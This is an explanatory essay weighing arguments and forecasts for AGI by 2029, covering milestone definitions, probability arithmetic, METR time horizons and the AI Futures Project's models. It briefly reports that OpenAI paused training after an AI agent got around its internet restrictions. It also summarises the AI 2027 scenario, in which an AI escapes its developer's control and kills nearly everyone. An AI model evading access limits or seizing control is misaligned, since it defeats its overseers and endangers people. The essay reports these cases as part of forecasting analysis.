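# Will AI reach AGI by 2029? The disagreement and how researchers argue about it

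## What the question asks: AGI, the year 2029 and a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to preparing a legal case. Several companies are trying to build it, and the people who follow their progress most closely disagree about whether it will exist by 2029. The podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026) brought together two of them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it around 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of experts, reported a much later median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update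 Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

Some of that spread is disagreement about the world. A good deal of it, though, comes from people forecasting different events against different deadlines.

### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project divides progress toward AGI into narrower milestones. An early one is the Automated Coder (AC), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly where a company would rather replace its human researchers with automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in virtually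 every kind of cognitive work, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use "AGI" to mean TED-AI in their April update. The Forecasting Research Institute instead defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Milestone | Work the AI can do | Whom it has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Software engineering inside an AI company | The company's engineers, working without AI |
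| SAR | AI research as a whole, including the choice of experiments | The world's best researchers, working without AI |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts at each task |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional in each |

A forecast date for one milestone does not apply to the others, because their definitions differ. The tests for AC and SAR compare AI alone with people alone, so an AI could pass either one even if the company would still gain from keeping some of its staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both in stronger terms, with an AC replacing the entire coding staff and a SAR making all human researchers obsolete. Older forecasts from the same group concern another milestone, the "superhuman coder", which in *Timelines Forecast* must do its coding tasks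 at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer.

The definition of TED-AI is also imprecise, because of the word "virtually". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is far harder than 98%. The complaint seems fair. If the last few tasks are the hard ones, two people could disagree about whether the same AI system qualifies, and their dates for TED-AI could differ by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has a lower bar for each kind of work (a very good professional, not the best alive) but allows no exceptions, so an AI system that falls short in one occupation doesn't qualify.

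AI companies also define AGI differently. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, by Hastings-Woodhouse, cites OpenAI's definition, which is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. An AI could do most of the world's paid office work and still fail this test.

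So one person can give very different dates for different milestones without contradicting herself. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over a lab's coding (AC) in 2028. She thinks "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction and learning from experiments, is harder to train, so she puts SAR in 2030. She puts TED-AI in 2034 because she expects slow progress in work that depends on vision or on years of context about a client. She expects a few awkward occupations to take until 2040. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly common. Depending on which milestone she is asked about, she can sound like a sceptic or like someone who expects everything to change soon. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, had a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition.

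Forecasters disagree about how far apart the milestones are. If a SAR speeds up research enough, the later ones could follow within months. Lifland and colleagues come close to this view. They expect SAR at some point in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A year earlier, Lifland had allowed for a longer gap. He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive within three years of an AC, and a 40% chance that it would take longer or never arrive. One reason it might take longer is that AI can write experiment code faster than a company can find the computing power to run the experiments.

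A forecast also depends on which event counts as the endpoint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several endpoints that people call "timelines": the development of a system with given abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The definitions of AC and SAR are based on what a company would prefer internally, so the public could learn of either milestone some time afterwards, and effects on employment could take longer still.

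### The deadline

"By 2029" can mean before 1 January 2029 or by the end of 2029. Counting from 1 December 2026, the first deadline leaves 25 months and the second leaves 37, which is almost 50% longer. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the first deadline, and assumes the chance is the same in every month until it arrives, would give it about 28% by the second.

People switch between the two even in careful conversation. Patel summarizes Erdil's estimate as around 20% before 2029, but in the recording Erdil gives 10–20% "over the next three years", a period that ends in November 2029.

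The year 2029 is prominent in large part because of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, and not because of any technical fact. He used an old forecasting method, in which forecasters estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs and then predict when computers will match it. The resulting dates have varied. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, while Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each arrived at the late 2020s in about 2000. Kurzweil settled on 2029 as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text tries to tell the machine from a person. Passing this test is a different milestone from any of the four in the table, and probably an easier one. Kurzweil repeated the date for decades and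 bet money on it in 2002.

Elon Musk renewed attention to the year in May 2022, when he wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. He did not say what would count as AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded by offering a bet.

The end of the decade is arguably a more natural boundary. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that AI companies have been multiplying the computing power they use for training at a rate they probably cannot sustain past 2030, because a trillion-dollar computing cluster is near the limit of what the US economy could afford. On this argument, if AGI has not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year starts to fall.

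### Probabilities, medians and conditions

A forecast of AGI is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes it will happen. The years before 2029 will happen only once, so nobody can measure how often AGI arrives in them, and people usually define the number through a bet instead. Someone who gives AGI before 2029 a 20% chance should consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives in time and nothing if it doesn't.

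Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the chance for divided by the chance against. 20% is 1 to 4, one in three is 1 to 2, and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. A finding that is twice as likely if AGI is about to arrive as if it isn't doubles the odds. To get from 20% to 50%, a person needs evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is about to arrive. That is a lot for one benchmark result but not for a year of surprises. Patel's guests agreed that the difference between them was not huge.

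By the same arithmetic, the outcome will be only weak evidence for one forecast over the other. If 2029 begins without AGI, the forecaster at 20% will have given that outcome 80% and the forecaster at 50% will have given it 50%, so the result favours the first by a ratio of only 1.6. If AGI does arrive in time, the result favours the second by a ratio of 2.5.

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. People mostly quote only its median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, which leaves out how widely the probability is spread. In December 2025 Lifland gave an AC a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between his 50% and 90% dates is about ten times the gap between his 10% and 50% dates. Although his median is in 2032, a straight line between his first two points gives about a 22% chance before the start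 of 2029. Similarly, Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any expert before 2029.

The most likely single year, or mode, usually falls before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. This difference caused confusion over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of superhuman AI named after the year 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to say that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

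Medians also go out of date, so a forecast in this field is of little use without the date it was made. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in the autumn of 2026, less than three months after the project's previous update. The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Many of the most striking numbers come with a condition. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, and this too, as thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays it, holds only in the absence of any slowing down. To get from a conditional forecast to a plain one takes two more guesses:

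P(AGI in time) = P(no slowdown) × P(AGI in time, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AGI in time, given a slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. She could report either 60% or 48% without contradicting herself, depending on whether she assumes there will be no slowdown.

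Before 2026 most readers could ignore the condition, since no leading company had stopped for long. Then OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it halted training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. These interruptions did not delay new models for long. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*. A two-week pause hardly matters over 25 months, but a one-year pause across the industry would use up about half of that time. The forecasters do not specify where between these two lengths a pause becomes "substantial".

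Christiano and the AI Futures Project both make forecasts that assume no pause in AI development, but they want a pause and are working towards one. If they succeed and AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, their forecasts will be neither right nor wrong.

### Time horizon and capabilities index

Two measurements come up in nearly every argument about these dates. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. METR uses over a hundred diverse software tasks, according to its own description, reproduced by Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length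 at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore fails about half of the two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is shorter.

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a doubling time and a guess at the horizon the milestone requires. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an AC from three years to one. Three years is about 1.6 doublings more than one year, so at his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone means AI would reach the required horizon about six months sooner.

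A capabilities index combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI; Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. A single benchmark can't distinguish models at every level of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score on that benchmark. This puts models that took overlapping sets of tests on one scale, even if no single test suits them all. The points have no natural unit, and no score marks AGI. Lifland and colleagues connect the index to SAR indirectly, by estimating how much each additional ECI point speeds up AI software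 research and extrapolating from there.

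## The case that AGI is likely by 2029

People who expect AGI before 2029 mostly don't claim that anyone already knows how to build it. They think a few more years of progress at the present rate would be enough, particularly once AI does some of the research itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Computing power, training data and research effort keep growing fast through 2028.
2. Known methods keep turning that growth into more capable AI.
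3. AI takes over the coding at AI companies, and then the research.
4. Automated research fixes the weaknesses that are left, in time for the deadline.

No author argues for all four premises at equal length, and some of the people who offer the best support for one premise don't conclude that AGI is likely by 2029.

### Growing inputs and four methods

*The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, March 2025), by Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from how fast the inputs to AI were growing. Companies had been increasing the computing power behind leading models more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms had also been cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Together these give a twelvefold annual increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or a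 factor of about 250,000 over five years. Todd put the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs, and GPT-4 at about 300,000. On these figures, a company could make another jump of about that size by around 2028.

Todd cited an estimate that such a training run would cost $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of a year's profits. He revised the article in October 2026, and the new version, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI at around $100 billion.

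Chips are a tighter limit. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. After one more doubling, AI companies would have to wait for new factories, which depend on lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours says chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029, in which case total computing power would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. That slowdown would come too late to affect a forecast about 2029 much, though it matters a lot for one about 2035. The premise about inputs is probably the safest of the four, although a recession, a war over Taiwan or a deliberate pause could make it fail sooner.

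To explain how companies turn these inputs into capability, Todd named four "drivers":

- **Pretraining.** A network predicts missing pieces of a vast body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the chains of reasoning that reach the right ones.
- **Thinking time.** The company spends more computation when the model answers, so that it can reason for longer.
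- **Agent software.** A program around the model gives it a memory, tools and a loop in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and revises the plan.

Reinforcement learning also helped supply training data, which had looked like the resource most likely to run short. A company can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them.

The best early evidence came from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer but others mostly can't, even with a search engine. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1, made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, scored 70%, about the same as the specialists. For agents, Todd pointed out that small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step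 from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from about 12% to about 82%.

The argument doesn't depend on any one of the four drivers. Gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing in 2024, just as reinforcement learning began to work. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says all four were still producing gains in October 2026. He expects researchers to find at least one more by 2030, because a new one has turned up every year or two.

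One good reason for doubt is that part of the speed of AI progress since 2024 may have been a one-off. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation, so companies could expand it very quickly. It now uses most of that computation, so it can grow only as fast as the total.

The other doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check. AI could become superhuman at well-defined problems but stay poor at the long, vague, context-heavy work that fills most jobs, and Todd himself considers this the strongest objection. 80,000 Hours replies that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite, and that AI can grade other AIs' work when judging an answer is easier than producing it. This favors early forecasts, but AI starts from a lower level on the messier tasks.

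Extrapolating the trend in task length is not quite enough to predict AGI by 2029. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. If the trend continues, models will be able to do month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. These are also tasks in coding, AI research and cybersecurity, where AI is strongest.

Todd's own conclusion is more modest than "likely by 2029". His 2025 article defined AGI roughly as AI that matches people at most knowledge work, while the 2026 version requires it to do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He thinks it is overconfident to put the probability of AGI before 2030 below 10%, and he considers AGI by 2035 more likely than not. If there is no major pause, he gives about a 40% chance to a "fast" scenario in which AI has transformative effects within a few years. He adds that his numbers can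 move by 25 points depending on the day.

### From automated coding to a date

To get from Todd's 40% to above 50%, a forecaster has to expect AI to speed up AI research. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail how that might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI mainly to accelerate its own research. It automates much of its coding in early 2026, has AI that outperforms its best engineers in early 2027, and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. In mid-2026, the Chinese government pools the efforts of its companies, whose models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and keeps control. Lifland discusses both endings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

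Kokotajlo uses the scenario as a schedule to compare with events, though a story this detailed almost certainly won't come true in full. The AI Futures Project estimated that, by August 2026, the world had moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the scenario, disagreed with the scenario's dates. It had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

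The group's formal dates come from the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model it released in December 2025. The model measures capability by effective compute, and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A forecaster estimates the level that an AC requires. The model then projects how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the required level. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AC needs a score 20 points above today's best model. At 15 points a year, the rate the group assumed in August 2026, that would take 16 months, or less if AI help speeds up research. Running the model many times with different parameter values produces a distribution of dates instead of a single date.

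Estimating the required level is the hard part. At first the group used METR's time horizon, although nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives. One is revenue: the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it had just achieved an AC. The alternative they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. (This is different from the speed-up in the company's research as a whole, which is smaller.)

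An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time can shrink as AI takes over more of the work, which probably helps explain why Kokotajlo's overall median is earlier, in November 2027.

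The result depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift, and the evidence for that estimate is poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. If the other two parameters stay the same, the predicted date for an AC is September 2027 with an uplift of 4, May 2029 with 1.2 and spring 2030 with 1.04.

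The doubling time is also unreliable. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey, according to a footnote from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues concede that employees probably overestimate their gains, but argue that a constant bias would not change the trend. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time to five months partly out of deference to colleagues.

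Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting nearly the same date with three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue. I would give that agreement less weight if it were the only support, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so their agreement is evidence only about how much effective compute an AC requires. The same people also chose all the parameters, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

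Automating coding would automate only part of AI research. In Todd's example, an engineer who spends half her time coding and does that part ten times faster gets less than twice as much done overall. The model therefore has a later stage in which AI acquires research taste, followed by an intelligence explosion, in which capability rises rapidly as AI systems improve AI research. The evidence on taste is recent and limited. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

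### How the forecasts moved

The authors have published enough medians to show how their forecasts respond to evidence.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | AC in January 2029 |

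The forecasts first moved later. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years after the *AI 2027* model's date, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Lifland's median moved by about two years. He had already distrusted the older model, and had said 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. Full automation of coding is also a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, so he changed his mind a little more than the dates suggest. After press reports misdescribed the revision, the group published a correction in January 2026 to stress that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes the correction.

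By April 2026 the dates had moved most of the way back. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland's median had moved from early 2032, slightly sooner than his December figure, to mid-2030. METR's updated time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to it. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AC required, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Outside the benchmarks, Anthropic's coding tool had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who were repeating their early predictions in private as well as in public.

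According to a reply in the comments on the April post from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a solid trend in uplift would be much better evidence than METR's. The group started using uplift in August, and its forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo accepted the model's forecast for an AC with slightly more confidence and subtracted one month based on the comparison with *AI 2027*.

His co-authors pushed the model's dates back. Lifland moved them because the model might contain unknown mistakes and data might run short. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. From August, the authors stated that they assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so the August medians aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

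I find the shifts and disagreements in these forecasts more informative than any single date. Kokotajlo's median moved about two years earlier in eight months, so another year of evidence could easily move it that far again in either direction. He and Lifland used the same model and data, but their medians were still 26 months apart. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post asked whether they were simply failing to persuade each other. Their uncertainty differed even more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

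These dates are also for an AC, and 80,000 Hours summarizes the group's view as AGI arriving one to three years later. The August figures therefore imply that Kokotajlo gave AGI before 2029 roughly even odds at most, and that the other two thought it less likely than not. The group's autumn forecasts gave earlier dates.

### Demski's case that nothing essential is missing

A critic could accept all of this about coding and still think that intelligence requires some ingredient that AI companies' present methods will never supply. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025), a written dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks general intelligence probably requires several ideas nobody has had yet. They discuss a probability of about 50% by 2029, or 60% within five years, for superintelligence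 that improves itself without limit, which is a stronger milestone than AGI.

Demski first argued that GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn from human writing, which makes human level a natural place to stop. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

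Demski's better argument is that companies have already overcome such ceilings twice. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people write in large quantities. In November 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as a good answer. In September 2024 it began releasing models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The ceiling for these models is what anyone can test, which can be far above human performance. Demski takes this as evidence that companies will change their methods again when the current ones stall.

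Demski then went through the ingredients that the models supposedly lack. One is data efficiency, since the models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing. He had once considered this a fundamental flaw, but he changed his mind after the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a human learner encounters. Entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2 by making some changes to the design and training on the same data repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen objected that GPT-2 is a much weaker model. Demski replied that the entrants had small budgets, and that his old view would have ruled out even this result.

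The models also did badly on new problems. When Demski discussed category theory, a branch of mathematics, with them, they explained textbook material correctly but made basic mistakes on anything slightly unfamiliar. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, they often assumed what they were meant to prove. He suspected that training was at fault because it rewards a model for giving the requested answer, not for admitting that it can't. His suspicion gained support in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems. Mathematics is the easiest field in which to check answers, though, so this success is weaker evidence about other kinds of original work.

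An audience member at an earlier live debate had compared Demski's replies to a game of whack-a-mole, because he could answer each weakness in AI as it came up but should expect others that nobody had noticed. Demski replied that companies can fail at making AI more capable and try again as often as they like. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves, he argued, because once AI has the abilities that matter for AI research, it can help with the rest.

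Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded. He thinks people rarely produce the ideas that matter, even with more free time, and he puts the chance that the companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%. Demski said a key point of disagreement is whether companies' near-term designs and training data can reach "the important stuff".

I think Demski makes it plausible that known methods could repair each known weakness, but he says much less about how long that would take. He expects the repairs soon mainly because he thinks AI will speed up the work. He also admits that his median for superintelligence had swung between years and decades, depending on whom he had talked to most recently.

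### If one premise fails

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To get the total above one half, each needs about 85%. This is a demanding standard, but it slightly understates the case, because AGI could arrive without automated research. A fairer calculation allows for both routes:

P(AGI in time) = P(AI automates research in time) × P(the remaining gaps close in time, given that) + P(it doesn't) × P(AGI in time anyway)

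AGI is unlikely to arrive by 2029 unless automated research speeds up progress. Without that acceleration, 80,000 Hours expects the trends to produce a "digital worker", able to do most jobs that people do on a computer, by the early 2030s. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2029 without the acceleration would need to put about 70% on automated research and another 70% on closing the gaps to reach 50% overall. The case for 2029 therefore depends on automated research, whereas Todd's conclusion that AGI is likely by 2035 could hold even if automated research fails.

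The premise about methods is easier to satisfy. One driver can stall if the others continue, and if Demski is right, AI can stay bad at many things as long as it is good at research. But automated research would then have to fix all the remaining weaknesses before the deadline.

There is little time for that. An AC in November 2027 would leave 13 months before 2029, one in May 2028 would leave seven, and Halstead's median leaves none. 80,000 Hours thinks automated research could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. That would be enough from Kokotajlo's date but might not be from the others. The revised model also gives very fast progress a lower probability, because it now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model with each batch of better algorithms.

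Two participants in the discussion of *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* disagree about this step. One thinks full automation of AI research probably requires new kinds of components, but faster algorithmic progress might supply them quickly. The other doubts that it would, because computing power for experiments is scarce. If that shortage persists, a company could have its Automated Coder in 2027 and still be waiting for experiments to finish at the start of 2029.

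## The case that AGI is unlikely by 2029

A single remaining obstacle would be enough to delay AGI past 2029, so someone can think AGI is unlikely by then without thinking it is impossible or even very far off. Suppose three obstacles each have a 40% chance of lasting until 2029. If they are independent, the chance of overcoming all three in time is 0.6³, or about 22%, which is close to Ege Erdil's estimate. But automated AI research might remove either all three or none, and that dependence would make the chance higher.

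Sceptics often give their reasons in one long list. One of them predicted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 that there would be no AGI on 1 January 2030 and that it would still not be imminent. The reasons included:

- Language models made very simple mistakes, such as missing that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024.
- The improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and from GPT-4 to o3-mini, were only moderate.
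- AGI needs deep scientific discoveries, which could take decades and showed no sign of coming.
- Robotics had made dismal progress, fully self-driving cars included.
- AI could not yet replace translators and had had little clear effect on productivity.
- Some well-known people with early dates for AGI had been wrong before.

The sceptic also cited expert surveys, the stock market, low scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and the insularity of the people who predict early AGI.

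These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. If AGI needs discoveries that nobody has made, nobody can build it yet. A weak effect on productivity might only mean that companies are slow to use the AI they have. The point about moderate progress has held up least well, since within two years AI was helping to prove famous conjectures.

The sceptic added a better argument in the comments. The theory that AI will soon improve itself very fast is compatible with almost any level of present ability, and people already held it before ChatGPT and before AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. For the same reason, today's weaknesses can't refute the theory, so a sceptic needs a reason to think that a particular weakness will last.

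### A missing ingredient

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI will take significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors), and that humanity still lacks some of them. By AGI he meant a system that changes the world in the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out. In his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075, though he put little trust in the numbers. He was no less sceptical in a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, where he put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

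Benson-Tilsen thinks current AI lacks the ability to gain ideas "originarily", which means forming them for oneself rather than copying them. For example, a child mostly forms the concept of a chair for herself and then attaches the word "chair" to it. An originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world, so someone who independently reinvents a known theorem has had one. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models take their concepts from the training data and can combine them in new ways, but can't rework them when a new context calls for it.

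Benson-Tilsen also thinks people misread impressive behaviour. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, listeners can safely infer that she can probably recognise the same structures elsewhere and say what would happen if one of their properties changed. That inference fails for language models, because companies optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples. So when a model does something remarkable, he concludes both that the model is more generally intelligent than he thought and that the task needed less general intelligence than he thought. He complains that many people draw only the first conclusion.

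The researcher Carl Shulman argued that AGI is unusually likely to arrive in this period because companies are increasing their computing power by orders of magnitude so quickly. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if companies are scaling up everything AGI needs. The number of original thinkers about intelligence has grown much less than the number of chips, and many new researchers work on variations of the same ideas. Some insights also depend on earlier ones, so hiring more people barely speeds them up.

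A common reply is that nothing obvious now stands in the way of AGI. Benson-Tilsen considers this weak evidence. A bridge doesn't hold weight because nothing prevents it from holding weight; engineers have to make it strong enough. Kokotajlo offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders succeed without understanding much about the animals' insides. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders select from genes that evolution has already refined, and AI developers have no such stock of working minds to select from. (If they were modifying digital copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.)

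He makes a similar objection to the claim that AI needs just one more thing, such as memory or self-play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, but the play children learn from is far richer. A company can therefore have a working version of self-play that is still far from everything self-play could do.

Continual learning, which is on his list of "one more things", is now probably the most popular candidate. It means that a system goes on learning from experience after its initial training, as an employee does in her first months in a job. Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that the lack of it limits what AI can do at work. He still thinks so, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He points out that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do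 his video editor's job. He expects superintelligence that soon because AI research has many measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so AI can become good at research while it is still bad at most jobs. That answers the objection only if research of this kind can produce continual learning. Benson-Tilsen's point about self-play applies here too, because an AI could invent some version of continual learning without inventing one as good as a person's.

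Demski replied more directly to the argument that models lack original ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he described an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of a function without showing them its code. The models could sometimes write the code, so they had inferred a rule that was nowhere in the data. This is at least a small case of an idea they didn't copy. Demski imagined a later system that would draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge, add every pattern it could infer, and repeat the process.

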